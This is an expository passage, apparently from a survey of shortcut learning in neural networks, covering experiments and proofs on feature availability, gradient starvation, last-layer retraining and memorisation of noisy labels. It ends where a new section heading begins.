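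The team trained six fully connected networks on 40,000 examples and tried 180 combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay for each. The best versions scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new data, about the accuracy possible with the linear feature alone. Randomising that feature reduced their accuracy to 50%. Without the linear feature in the data, the same networks learned the slabs from the same number of examples and scored about 100%, so adding the easy but imperfect feature had lowered their accuracy by about five percentage points.

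The networks' training accuracy was higher, between 98.4% and 99.9%. About 2,000 training examples lie on the wrong side of the best threshold, and the networks fitted most of them. They must have done this largely by memorising them, because learning the slabs would also have raised accuracy on new examples.

Averaging several networks did not help. The team repeated the experiment with a linear feature of reliability 0.75 and a training set small enough for the networks to overfit. Ensembles of three, five and ten networks all scored about 75%, because every member relied on the linear feature and misclassified the same examples.

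These results seem to conflict with those of Kirichenko and colleagues, whose networks learned the core feature of Dominoes images well when the shortcut had a reliability of 0.99. The most likely explanation is that the core features differ in difficulty. Pictures of different objects usually differ in average brightness or colour, so a network can begin to tell them apart within a few steps and refine the distinction later. The slabs have no such simple difference to learn first. A network may therefore fail to learn a perfectly reliable slab but still learn a perfectly reliable object in a photograph.

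### Varying reliability and availability separately

Replacing a linear feature with a slab or an XOR changes its availability in one large jump. Hermann and colleagues wanted to vary availability gradually without affecting reliability, so they generated data in three steps:

1. They chose a label y of +1 or −1.
2. They drew a shortcut value z_s and a core value z_c from bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on yμ_s and yμ_c. Within each class, the two values had a correlation of 0.6.
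3. They multiplied each value by a size α, spread it over 100 inputs in a fixed random direction, and added the two results.

The sign of z is the feature's prediction, so the centre μ determines the reliability. A centre of 1.28 gives ρ = 0.9, and a centre of 1.04 gives ρ = 0.85. The size α does not affect reliability. The researchers fixed the core feature's reliability at ρ_c = 0.9 and varied ρ_s and the ratio α_s/α_c.

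To measure which feature a network relied on, they tested it on a grid of 900 points covering all combinations of z_s and z_c. If the network's prediction ŷ is +1 or −1, its reliance on the shortcut is

reliance = |average of ŷ·sign(z_s)| − |average of ŷ·sign(z_c)|

Reliance is 1 for a classifier that uses only the shortcut and −1 for one that uses only the core feature. A model's shortcut bias is its reliance minus that of the statistically optimal classifier. At ρ_s = 0.85, the optimal classifier gives z_s a weight of 0.42 and z_c a weight of 1.03. Its accuracy is 90.7%, compared with 90% for the core feature alone and 85% for the shortcut alone.

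The main experiment used eight-layer networks and 3,200 training examples. When the two features were equally reliable, the networks relied more on the larger one. When the shortcut was large enough, they relied more on it even though it was less reliable. One such network, whose decision boundary the paper plots, had a bias of 0.53. The pattern also held when the within-class correlation was 0.4 or 0.8.

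The bias also depended on the network's depth and activation function. With a shortcut 64 times larger than the core feature and ρ_s = 0.85, deeper networks had a larger bias. Linear networks had little bias, but a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce a bias. All the networks were trained for 100 epochs, so the experiments do not show whether much longer training would have reduced the bias.

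The trained networks also preferred the shortcut when the two features were equally large but the core feature was nested under several layers of a random network.

### Size and background in images

In images, a feature's size can be the number of pixels it covers. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square at random positions, and coloured the circle by the value of the shortcut feature and the square by the value of the core feature. When both features had a reliability of 0.9, a ResNet-18 relied more on the circle as it grew from one to five times the size of the square. When the circle was four times the size of the square, the network was biased towards the circle even if it was less reliable.

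A background usually covers more of a photograph than the object in front of it, so the same effect could explain part of models' reliance on backgrounds in Waterbirds. To test this, the researchers made training sets of 1,200 Waterbirds images, keeping the bird's reliability at 0.99 and varying the background's. As the background became more reliable, accuracy fell steeply on images where bird and background disagreed. The optimal classifier would have been much less sensitive to this change.

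The same pattern appeared in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with "attractive" as the core label and "smiling" as the shortcut. This result is harder to interpret. Attractiveness is a matter of opinion, so it is unclear what visible feature the network was supposed to learn.

In both cases, the researchers inferred that the shortcut was more available from the network's overreliance on it. They then manipulated the availability of Waterbirds backgrounds directly by enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background, turning it grey, blurring it or adding noise. They trained at least 500 networks for each type of change. Networks trained on images with less available backgrounds relied more on the bird. Maps of the pixels that influenced the predictions showed that a network trained on small birds relied mostly on the background, while one trained on large birds relied mostly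 on the bird. Networks pretrained on ImageNet also responded to these changes.

Some of the manipulations may also have affected reliability. Removing most of a lake or covering it in noise makes it hard to recognise, which adds feature noise to the background. Enlarging the bird makes it more available but also hides the background, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. The drawn shapes are better evidence here because changing a circle's size does not change its colour.

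### The neural tangent kernel account

Hermann and colleagues also offered a mathematical explanation of why nonlinear networks, unlike linear ones, are biased. It uses the *neural tangent kernel* (NTK), a function k(x, x′) that measures how much a gradient step on example x′ changes the network's output on example x. In an infinitely wide network, this function stays constant during training, so one can split the network's output into *eigenfunctions*, patterns of output across the data that the network learns independently.

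One way to measure how much a network relies on a feature is to change the feature's size slightly and calculate how much the shape of the learned function changes. This sensitivity is called ζ. In the approximation used to calculate it, a linear network has only one eigenfunction. Changing a feature's size scales the output without changing its shape, so the network is equally insensitive to both features.

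A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units has two eigenfunctions, and the sizes of the features affect how they combine. For such a network, the difference in sensitivity is

|ζ_s| − |ζ_c| = C(α_s²μ_s² − α_c²μ_c²), where C is positive

The network relies more on the feature with the larger product αμ, so a less reliable feature can make up for its smaller μ with a larger α. The table applies the formula to a core feature with ρ_c = 0.9.

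| Reliability of the shortcut ρ_s | Centre μ_s | Size ratio α_s/α_c above which the network relies more on the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.28 | 1.0 |
| 0.85 | 1.04 | 1.2 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 1.9 |
| 0.60 | 0.25 | 5.1 |

These ratios indicate the direction of the bias but are only a rough guide to its strength. The derivation assumes an infinitely wide network with two layers, and it replaces the true kernel of a ReLU network with a simpler quadratic one. It also assumes that examples of the same class hardly vary, but in the researchers' experiments the standard deviation within a class was 1 and the centres were at most 1.28 from zero. The sensitivities are also ninth derivatives, because all the lower ones are equal for the two features.

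The result for linear networks also applies only to the fully trained classifier. Even if a feature's size does not affect that classifier, a larger feature still has more influence early in training, as the calculation of the first gradient step showed.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, object to the assumption that examples of the same class hardly vary, since real images clearly do. They studied linear networks on data that form clusters, with most examples in clusters where the shortcut agrees with the label. Each eigenfunction has an eigenvalue λ, and under the squared error the remaining error in that pattern shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt). If the cluster centres lie at right angles to one another, the eigenvalue for a cluster is

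λ = V + πm²

Here π is the cluster's share of the examples, m is the distance of its centre from zero, and V is the average variance within clusters. The formula combines how common a pattern is with how large it is, much as αμ combines reliability with size. The network therefore learns patterns from large clusters first.

Large clusters also have more influence after training. The final weight on a cluster's direction has magnitude πm/(V + πm²), where π is the cluster's share of the examples, m is the distance to its centre and V is the variance. Suppose two majority clusters hold 45% of the examples each, two minority clusters hold 5% each, and all the centres are at distance 1. With a variance of 0.01, the weights are 0.98 for a majority cluster and 0.83 for a minority one, so an analysis that assumes almost no variance would largely miss the effect. With a variance of 0.5, the weights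 are 0.47 and 0.09.

This seems to contradict the claim that linear networks have no bias because the two papers measure different things. Lim and colleagues derive the weights of the best linear fit to the training data. By Hermann and colleagues' standard, much of this extra weight may be a sensible use of a common pattern rather than a bias.

Lim and colleagues also proposed a way to measure availability in real datasets. Let g be a list of +1s and −1s that labels the training images according to some feature, and let K be the table of kernel values for every pair of images. The availability of g is

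A = gᵀKg / (‖g‖²‖K‖)

This number is large when g resembles the eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues, which the network learns fastest. In a pretrained ResNet-18, labels based on the shortcut had higher availability than the true labels on both Waterbirds and CelebA. In a version of MNIST with a patch in the corner of some images, the patch's availability increased as its size grew from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels.

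The results for Waterbirds and CelebA are partly circular. Lim and colleagues chose the shortcut labels by hand after looking at the network's predictions on test images, so the labels were bound to resemble what the network had learned. The kernel of a finite network also changes during training and may come to reflect features the network already uses. The MNIST result doesn't have the labeling problem, because the patch was part of the dataset from the start.

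Lim and colleagues acknowledge other ways the measure can fail. A more distant cluster has a larger eigenvalue but can have a smaller weight in the trained network, so a feature the network learns quickly need not have the most influence at the end of training. The measure may also miss a shortcut if a stronger one is present.

### When two features are similarly difficult

The experiments so far mostly compare features of very different difficulty. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*, a post from the 2023 SERI MATS research training programme, predicts that when two solutions are similarly complex, a network will learn both at least partly. It argues that SGD makes whichever improvement is easiest at each moment, so it can find two useful rules one after the other more easily than a single rule of the same total complexity that is useless until complete.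 If each of ten settings has two possible values, guessing all ten correctly takes up to 1,024 attempts. Doing this twice takes up to 2,048, whereas guessing 20 settings at once takes up to 1,048,576.

To test the prediction, the researchers combined each MNIST digit with one of ten patterns, so that either one was enough to determine the label. They designed the two tasks to be about equally complex. The network learned both at comparable rates and developed a separate module for each. When they moved the weights in a direction that disabled the pattern module, the digit module still worked well on its own. But the loss on the combined images rose, so the network had been using both modules.

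The post uses a simple calculation to show why a network benefits from a second feature that seems redundant: it can correct errors left by the first. Suppose each module is certain and correct on 90% of images and guesses among the ten labels on the rest. One module alone has an average loss of 0.1 × ln 10, or 0.23. If the two modules fail independently, both have to guess on only 1% of images, and the average loss falls to 0.023.

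The same reasoning suggests why the slab networks learned only the linear feature when it was perfectly reliable, since no errors remained for the slabs to correct. But that reasoning does not explain why the networks also failed to use the slabs when the linear feature was wrong on 5% of examples. Using the slabs would then have reduced the loss, but memorising the exceptions was apparently easier.

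The post offers limited evidence. It gives no figures for the "comparable rates", and both features had a reliability of 1, so the experiment did not test how a network trades off reliability against ease. In a second test, on modular addition, the network often learned two or three redundant circuits together, which does not quite fit the post's account of rules learned one at a time.

Even when features are similarly difficult, a network may not learn all of them. The Microsoft team also trained networks on data made up only of five-interval slabs, all equally simple and perfectly reliable, with too few examples to avoid overfitting. Single networks scored about 75% on new data. Ensembles of five scored about 15 percentage points higher than single networks, and ensembles of ten about 20 points higher, because different networks had learned different slabs depending on their random starting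 weights.

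## How a learned shortcut slows the core feature

A shortcut can slow the learning of the core feature even when a network has enough units and examples to learn both. Once the network has fitted the shortcut, it classifies the majority examples correctly and with some confidence, so these examples add little to the gradient. The core feature also predicts their labels, but little error remains to drive the network to learn it. Pezeshki and colleagues (2021) studied this effect, which they called *gradient starvation*. When each feature simply predicts one class or the other, one can calculate how much gradient remains once the network has learned the shortcut.

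### How much gradient remains

In the earlier set of 1,000 training examples, the core feature is always right and the shortcut is right on 900. Under the loss ln(1 + e^(−y·f)), each example pushes on the weights with a strength of 1/(1 + e^(y·f)). The output f starts at zero, so every example pushes with strength 0.5. All 1,000 push the network towards the core feature, for a total of 500.

Now suppose the network learns only the shortcut. Its output is γ_s·z_s, where z_s is the shortcut's prediction (+1 or −1) and γ_s is the network's confidence in it. As in the single-layer classifier, the average loss is lowest at

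γ_s = ln(ρ_s/(1 − ρ_s))

which is 2.2 when ρ_s = 0.9. Each majority example now pushes with strength 1 − ρ_s, or 0.1, and each minority example with strength ρ_s, or 0.9. The 900 majority examples therefore contribute 90 in total, and the 100 minority examples contribute another 90. For the shortcut, these two amounts cancel and it stops growing. For the core feature they add up to 180, which is 36% of the original 500.

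In general, the average push towards the core feature falls from 1/2 to 2ρ_s(1 − ρ_s), so the fraction that remains is

4ρ_s(1 − ρ_s)

Qiu and colleagues derived this factor for a network in which one part has fully learned the shortcut and the rest still has an output close to zero. In their derivation, the gradient for the rest of the network has the same direction as it would on data with an uninformative shortcut but is smaller, so at this stage the shortcut only delays learning of the core feature.

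Squared error gives the same factor. The shortcut's best weight is then 2ρ_s − 1, which leaves a fraction 1 − (2ρ_s − 1)² = 4ρ_s(1 − ρ_s) of the core gradient. Other losses can give a different factor. Under the exponential loss e^(−y·f), the fraction is 2√(ρ_s(1 − ρ_s)), which is 0.60 at ρ_s = 0.9 instead of 0.36. An imperfect core feature's gradient shrinks by the same factor if its errors are independent of the shortcut's.

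| Reliability of the shortcut ρ_s | Confidence γ_s | Core gradient that remains | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.96 | 1.04 times |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.75 | 1.3 times |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.36 | 2.8 times |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.19 | 5.3 times |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.04 | 25 times |

The last column assumes that learning time is inversely proportional to the gradient, which is roughly true in two-layer linear networks. Raising ρ_s from 0.6 to 0.75 reduces the core feature's gradient by about a fifth, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 reduces it by about nine tenths. At a reliability of 1, there are no minority examples, the best confidence is infinite, and the core gradient shrinks towards zero.

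Half of the remaining gradient always comes from the minority examples, however few there are. If a network learned the Waterbirds backgrounds perfectly and nothing about the birds, the 240 minority images among the 4,795 training images would supply half of its gradient towards learning the birds.

The core feature's gradient shrinks only once the network has fitted the shortcut, so the slowdown starts almost from the first step when the shortcut is highly available and later when it is harder to learn. The size of the slowdown depends on how reliable the shortcut is.

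### Experiments with parities and staircases

Qiu and colleagues tested these predictions on strings of bits coded as +1 and −1. One group of bits determined the core feature, a separate group determined the shortcut, and the rest were irrelevant. The label always matched the core feature, so ρ_c = 1.

The features were either parities, which a network has to learn all at once, or staircases, which it can learn one bit at a time. A staircase of degree d is the sign of the sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂⋯x_d. Learning time grows exponentially with the number of bits for parities, but only polynomially for staircases.

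The network had one hidden layer of 100 units and received new examples at every step, so it could not succeed by memorising. The researchers measured how long the network took to reach a correlation of 0.95 between its predictions and the core feature on balanced data, which is equivalent to 97.5% accuracy.

Simpler shortcuts delayed learning of the core feature more, as expected from the timing argument, but even a shortcut almost as complex as the core feature caused a substantial delay. The shortcut's reliability, ρ_s, made little difference until about 0.8, after which the time needed to learn the core feature rose sharply. With unlimited data, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly even at ρ_s = 0.99.

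Qiu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the threshold at 0.8. One is that the shortcut's initial gradient exceeds the core feature's only above a certain reliability. For parities, they calculated that the shortcut's gradient is proportional to 2ρ_s − 1 and that adding two bits to a parity divides its gradient by roughly the total number of input bits. This could produce a threshold when the two parities are almost equally long. But with a 4-bit shortcut, a 10-bit core feature and 21 input bits, the shortcut has the larger gradient once ρ_s passes about 0.52.

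They also suggest that when the shortcut is very reliable, gradient descent has more trouble undoing what the hidden units have learned. The factor 4ρ_s(1 − ρ_s) may explain much of the pattern even if there is no real threshold, since it is still 0.64 at a reliability of 0.8 and falls quickly above that.

Parity and staircase features also produced different learning curves. With a 4-bit parity as the shortcut, a 10-bit parity as the core feature and ρ_s = 0.9, the network learned the shortcut completely before it made progress on the core feature. With staircases of degree 7 and 14, it learned parts of both features at once.

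The network can begin learning both features immediately because the first bit of each correlates with the label at the start of training. This correlation is 0.25 for the degree-7 shortcut and 0.21 for the degree-14 core feature. The core feature falls behind only later. This overlap in learning is a problem for methods that stop training early to identify minority examples.

### Separate units and lasting shortcuts

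In both tasks, the hidden units divided into two groups. Some developed large weights on the shortcut bits early in training and kept them, while the others later learned the core feature. The same division appeared in a four-layer network trained on staircases, where the core units in each layer drew mainly on core units in the layer below.

For parities, Qiu and colleagues proved that a hidden unit that has learned the shortcut stops learning about the core feature. If a ReLU unit's weights on the shortcut bits are large enough, those bits alone determine whether its output is above zero. When the output is above zero, the core bits affect it only through a weighted sum, which cannot correlate with their parity, so the gradient on the unit's core weights is zero. Shortcuts therefore use up hidden units as well as gradient, and a small network may not have enough units left to learn the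 core feature.

The evidence for separate groups of units in image networks is weaker. Qiu and colleagues froze networks trained on three image datasets, fitted one new last layer to predict the core feature and another to predict the shortcut, and counted the units with large weights in each. On Waterbirds, 135 units had large weights for the core feature and 72 for the shortcut, with 6 in common. But a ResNet-50 has 2,048 units in its last hidden layer, so random selections of 135 and 72 units would share about five. The overlaps on Dominoes images (5 units) and CelebA (12 units) are also close to what chance would produce, so none of the three overlaps shows that training separated the features.

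When the shortcut was very reliable, the networks also kept it after they had learned the core feature. It remained easy to decode and its units kept large weights, even after long training with a penalty on large weights. At a reliability of about 0.6, the shortcut became harder to decode and its weights shrank as the network learned the core feature.

The loss gives a reason to keep it. Let the network's output be γ_c·z_c + γ_s·z_s, where z_c is the core feature's prediction and γ_c is the network's confidence in it. The average loss is

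ρ_s·ln(1 + e^(−γ_c − γ_s)) + (1 − ρ_s)·ln(1 + e^(−γ_c + γ_s))

The value of γ_s that minimises the loss falls as γ_c grows. Qiu and colleagues write that it approaches zero, but minimising the loss shows that it falls only to ½·ln(ρ_s/(1 − ρ_s)), half its original value. At ρ_s = 0.9, it falls from 2.2 to 1.1.

The shortcut remains useful even when the core feature classifies every example correctly, because it adds confidence on the majority examples. It does little harm to accuracy if γ_c is much larger than γ_s. Under squared error, the shortcut would stop being useful once the core feature fit every label exactly.

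The slowdown also eases as the network learns the core feature. The fraction of the core gradient that remains rises from 4ρ_s(1 − ρ_s) towards the square root of that value. When ρ_s is 0.9, the fraction rises from 0.36 towards 0.60, and when ρ_s is 0.99, it rises from 0.04 towards 0.20. The slowdown is therefore worst at the beginning, when the core feature hardly influences the output.

### A proof for XOR with a linear shortcut

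The calculation of the gradient factor starts from a network that has already learned the shortcut. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) instead followed training from random starting weights. Each input has d bits, coded as +1 or −1. The label is −x₁x₂, the XOR of the first two bits. The third bit is the shortcut, which agrees with the label with probability ρ_s. The paper's λ is the minority share, 1 − ρ_s. The other bits are random.

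They analysed a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained with SGD on new examples at every step. Unlike many earlier proofs, theirs trains both layers together and does not replace the network with a linear approximation. Training passes through three phases:

1. *Alignment.* Within a few steps, each hidden unit's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as the unit's output weight. A unit that raises the output then responds more strongly when the shortcut predicts +1.
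2. *Growth.* The shortcut weights grow exponentially. The core weights can also grow at an exponential rate, but the push that starts them off is smaller by a factor of about √d. By the end of this phase, the network's predictions follow the shortcut on almost all inputs.
3. *Suppression.* This phase takes up most of training. The network is now confident on majority examples, so the shortcut weights grow more slowly. The gradient towards the XOR shrinks exponentially as this confidence rises, and the core weights hardly grow.

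Margalit Glasgow had proved that a network trained without a shortcut can learn the XOR from a number of examples only slightly larger than d. In their main theorem, LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that after a comparable number of training steps, a network trained with the shortcut is close to 100% accurate on majority examples and close to 0% accurate on minority ones. When the starting weights are very small, their proof requires larger batches than Glasgow's. In that case, the network sees more examples than it would need without the shortcut and still fails to learn the XOR.

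The theorem holds only if the minority share shrinks faster than 1/log d as the number of inputs grows. The shortcut's reliability must therefore approach 1, and no fixed value below 1 satisfies the condition. The proof needs this assumption only in the third phase, where the shortcut weights grow at a rate proportional to

ρ_s − 1/(1 + e^(−γ))

where γ is the network's average confidence in the shortcut. Growth stops when γ reaches ln(ρ_s/(1 − ρ_s)), the same value that minimised the loss earlier. If ρ_s approaches 1, this limit keeps rising and the shortcut can suppress the XOR throughout the period that the theorem covers. If ρ_s is fixed, the shortcut stops growing while some gradient towards the XOR remains.

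The theorem is consistent with the parity experiments, in which networks eventually learned the core feature at ρ_s = 0.99, because it covers only the time needed to learn the XOR alone. Those networks trained for much longer, with a fixed minority share.

For fixed reliabilities, LaBonte and Muthukumar describe their simulations and simplified calculation as preliminary evidence. They simulated networks with 100 inputs and 10 hidden units. When the minority share was large enough, several units began to learn the XOR at around step 500, and the shortcut weights fell after first rising. In similar simulations with 50 hidden units, the network eventually classified both groups perfectly. As in the experiments with parities and staircases, different units represented the two features and the shortcut did not disappear. More units learned the XOR when the minority share was larger.

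The simplified calculation follows a single hidden unit whose shortcut weight has already reached its limit. The unit's core weight then grows exponentially at the rate

R = 2ρ_s(1 − ρ_s)·ln(ρ_s/(1 − ρ_s))

The first part is the remaining gradient derived above. The logarithm appears because the unit's output weight, which multiplies its gradient, has grown along with the shortcut weight. If the core weight starts at 0.001, it overtakes the shortcut weight after about 18 units of time at ρ_s = 0.9 and 84 at 0.99. One unit of time is 1/(learning rate) steps.

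The formula is less believable for weak shortcuts. At ρ_s = 0.6 it gives 33 time units, longer than at 0.9, although a weak shortcut should interfere less. This is probably because the calculation places both features in one hidden unit, which has a small output weight when the shortcut is weak. In the simulated networks, separate hidden units learned the two features.

The proof covers only networks with one hidden layer, binary inputs, and a single shortcut competing with a single core feature. Real datasets may contain several of each.

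### What a network represents but does not use

A slow core feature may still develop in the hidden layers while the last layer relies mostly on the shortcut. The procedure that measures decodability can then also correct this reliance. Kirichenko and colleagues proposed this remedy, called *last-layer retraining*, and Izmailov and colleagues tested it more widely. It works on Waterbirds, so the frozen layers must already have contained most of the information needed to recognise the birds.

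Qiu and colleagues examined how retraining changes the last layer of their networks. The table gives the average size of the weights on core and shortcut units.

| Last layer | Parity: core | Parity: shortcut | Staircase: core | Staircase: shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After ordinary training | 1.53 | 0.97 | 1.38 | 0.77 |
| Retrained on the original data | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Retrained on balanced data | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

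The ratios between weights matter more than their absolute sizes, because multiplying every weight by the same number does not change the predictions. For parities, the core weights were 1.6 times as large as the shortcut weights after ordinary training and 57 times as large after retraining on balanced data. This is expected, because the loss is lowest with zero confidence in the shortcut when ρ_s = 0.5. Retraining on the original data also helped, but less, because the shortcut still predicted the label there and keeping some weight on it lowered the loss.

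Retraining improved accuracy the most early in training, when the hidden layers already contained some information about the core feature but the shortcut still had far more influence on the output.

A new last layer cannot recover information that the hidden layers do not provide. Qiu and colleagues made a harder version of the Dominoes images, with cats and dogs as the core feature and cars and trucks as the shortcut. They also made a harder staircase task with a limited training set. The next table shows their correlations converted to accuracies on balanced data.

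| Task | Trained without a useful shortcut | Trained with the shortcut | After last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs (ρ_s = 0.95) | 85% | 69% | 78% |
| Staircase (ρ_s = 0.9) | 88% | 78% | 81% |

Retraining the last layer recovered about half of the lost accuracy on the images and less than a third on the staircases. The shortcut had apparently damaged the hidden layers as well as the last one, in a way that a linear layer could not repair.

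Hermann and Lampinen found a more extreme case with their bit strings, where a linear decoder could not recover the unused XOR feature when a network relied on the easy one. An XOR, like the slabs, has no simpler version that a network could learn first and refine later, which may explain why this result differs from those on Waterbirds and Dominoes images. The bit-string networks also had few training examples, so they could reduce the remaining error by memorising exceptions.

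A learned shortcut probably slows the core feature more because the two compete to predict the same label than because networks are generally unable to represent difficult features. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to report two features through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of one bit, and the difficult one was the parity of four others. Each output had its own label and error, so learning the easy feature did not remove the error that drove learning of the difficult one. The networks learned the easy feature first but eventually reported both perfectly on new examples.

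Even then, the easy feature dominated the networks' internal activity, explaining far more of the variance in the last hidden layer than the difficult feature did. Its share kept growing long after the network had fully learned it, especially while the network was learning the difficult feature. In a plot of the two largest patterns of activity, the examples formed two clusters that depended only on the easy feature. A reader might conclude from this plot that the network had not learned the parity, although its outputs gave the parity without error.

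Learning order explains part of this imbalance. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on the difficult feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still explained more variance. A network can also compute a difficult feature in several ways, and the activity involved may not match the feature's final value. So they counted all activity that reflected any combination of the relevant bits, and the gap disappeared when the difficult feature was also trained first.

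A feature's frequency also affects how much variance it explains. Features present in 10% of examples explained less than equally difficult ones present in 50%, even though the networks predicted both perfectly.

The bias towards easy features was common but not universal. Combining the Adam optimiser with dropout, which switches off random units during training, could produce a slight bias towards the difficult feature. On images of coloured and textured shapes, convolutional networks without skip connections represented colour most strongly. ResNets, which have these connections, favoured shape, although they also learned colour fastest and shape slowest.

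These results complicate the search for a core feature that a shortcut has suppressed. If the core feature explains little of the variance in the network's activity, the network may have failed to learn it, or may compute it perfectly in a small part of that activity. Training a decoder on the feature can often distinguish these cases. But a heavy penalty on large weights could make the decoder miss a weakly represented feature, because the decoder would need large weights to amplify the small signal.

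### When the shortcut only narrows the options

With more than two classes, a shortcut may rule out some labels without identifying the correct one. Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, created this situation by combining handwritten digits with photographs of automobiles, trucks, cats and dogs. The photograph determined the label, but in training the digit 1 appeared only with automobiles and cats, and another digit only with trucks and dogs.

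Much like a decision tree, the trained network used the digit to narrow the choice to two labels and then used the photograph to choose between them. On test images that combined digits and photographs freely, it assigned 99.7% of those with a 1 to automobile or cat. When one of these showed a dog, the network almost always labeled it "cat".

The gradient factor helps to explain these errors. Among the vehicles, the digit distinguishes automobiles from trucks with a reliability of 1, so it can remove all the error from which the network would have learned to tell them apart in the photograph. The same is true of cats and dogs. But the digit's reliability for distinguishing vehicles from animals is only 0.5, which is no better than chance, so the photograph keeps its full gradient for that distinction. The shortcut therefore interfered with the part of the core feature that separates the classes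 within each group, but left the part that separates vehicles from animals almost intact.

Du then retrained the last layer on data with the same mixture of digits and photographs as the test set and compared the result with a network trained on photographs alone.

| Network | Correct among the four classes | Correct as vehicle or animal |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the digits | 49.2% | 96.8% |
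| After last-layer retraining | 68.1% | 97.6% |
| Trained on photographs alone | 87.8% | 98.3% |

Testing only whether the network could distinguish vehicles from animals would hardly have detected the shortcut. Retraining the last layer recovered about half the lost accuracy on the four classes. If the hidden layers had contained only the difference between vehicles and animals, retraining could not have raised the accuracy much above 50%. Some finer information therefore survived, although an untrained network might also have provided some of it.

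When Du reversed the roles, so that the digit determined the label and the photograph only narrowed the options, the network ignored the photograph and reached 99.2% accuracy on freely mixed test images. The digits were easy to learn and always right, so they left almost no error for the photographs to reduce. The same pattern held between digits and small white patches in the corner of the image. Networks used the patches to narrow the options when the digits determined the label, but ignored the digits when the patches determined it. Du cautions that such clear hierarchies may be hard to find outside artificial datasets.

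## What networks learn first when labels are randomly corrupted

A minority example contradicts the shortcut, but the core feature still predicts its label. A mislabelled example contradicts the core feature too, and if the error is random, no other feature predicts the label. The network can fit such an example only by memorising it, which usually happens well after it has learned the correctly labelled examples.

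### Why wrong labels take longer to fit

Suppose a training set has 100 examples, half from each class, and 20 of the labels are wrong, so η = 0.2. Each example has a core feature z, which is +1 or −1 depending on its true class. It also has a private input, such as a speck of dust in one photograph, which equals 1 for that example and 0 for all others. A linear classifier has a weight w on the core feature and a separate weight v on each private input, so its output for an example is wz + v. Nakkiran and colleagues used a linear model with the same basic design.

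All the weights start at zero, so under the loss ln(1 + e^(−y·f)) each example contributes a gradient of magnitude 0.5 to every weight it affects. For the shared weight w, the 80 clean examples contribute 40 upward and the 20 mislabelled ones contribute 10 downward, for a net 30 upward. Each private weight gets a gradient of 0.5 from its own example only, so w starts to grow 60 times as fast as any private weight. With n examples, of which a fraction η are mislabelled, the ratio is n(1 − 2η).

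After about a dozen steps of gradient descent on the summed loss, with a step size of 0.01, w is within a tenth of ln 4, or 1.39, the best confidence for a feature with a reliability of 0.8. The classifier assigns all 100 examples to their true class, so it agrees with 80 of the training labels.

At this point each clean example pushes with strength 0.2 and each mislabelled one with strength 0.8. Their pushes on the shared weight cancel because each group's total is 16. The pushes on the private weights don't cancel, and the mislabelled examples' private weights grow four times as fast as the clean examples'. After about 240 steps they exceed w, and the classifier begins to reproduce the wrong labels. Fitting these labels takes roughly 20 times as long as learning the shared feature.

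With more than two classes, random errors interfere even less because they are spread over several wrong labels. With ten classes and errors spread evenly over the nine wrong ones, the true class remains the most common label as long as η is below 0.9. At η = 0.8, 20% of the examples in each class have the correct label, and 8.9% have each wrong label.

The calculation assumes that the classifier can use the shared feature from the first step and that the errors follow no pattern. Memorisation is also harmless in this calculation, because a private input is never active on a new example. But with real images, if a network memorises a wrong label using a background detail, its predictions for similar images may also change.

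### Random labels and real ones

Interest in this subject grew after *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang et al., 2016) showed that several standard networks could easily fit training data whose labels had been replaced with random ones. Their accuracy on new data was no better than chance.

Zhang and colleagues' networks fit random labels, which was a problem for a common explanation of why networks generalise. According to that explanation, networks have far more parameters than training examples and can in principle represent almost any labelling, but training may only ever reach a small set of simple functions. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that a network restricted in this way should have failed to fit random labels. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) judged that the field still had no satisfactory explanation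 five years after the result appeared at a conference.

A network that can memorise every training example need not do so when the data contain a pattern. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) compared training on real data with training on noise. They trained a fully connected network for one pass through the data from each of 100 random initialisations, and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples.

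On real data, the network got many examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time, presumably because some fit the common patterns better than others. When the researchers replaced the inputs with random noise, the examples differed in difficulty no more than expected by chance. With real inputs and random labels, they differed slightly more than expected by chance, so the network probably still used shared patterns to some extent.

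Arpit and colleagues also measured how long networks took to reach 100% training accuracy. Adding more examples lengthened training much more when some of the inputs were noise. Based on the calculation above, this may be because a new real example mostly pushes the weights in a direction they are already moving, whereas a random one requires a separate change. The researchers could also use dropout to make noise harder to fit without reducing accuracy on real data.

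Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) showed in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* that networks can learn even when the correct label is only slightly more common than each wrong one. They added 100 randomly labelled examples to MNIST for every clean one and still obtained over 90% accuracy on new digits. If the random labels fall evenly on the ten digits, each group of 101 labels contains about 11 for the true digit and 10 for each of the others.

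Such a small surplus is useful only when there are enough examples for the effects of the random labels to average out. Rolnick and colleagues found that greater dilution required a larger training set. They describe label noise as reducing the effective batch size, because much of the gradient from a noisy batch cancels out, leaving an update only as good as one from a smaller clean batch. Their result also held when the errors favoured classes that are easily confused.

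In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) tracked mislabelled examples in a 34-layer image network trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random. Early in training, the network predicted the true class for many of these examples, but later it switched to the wrong labels it had been given.

### Two proofs

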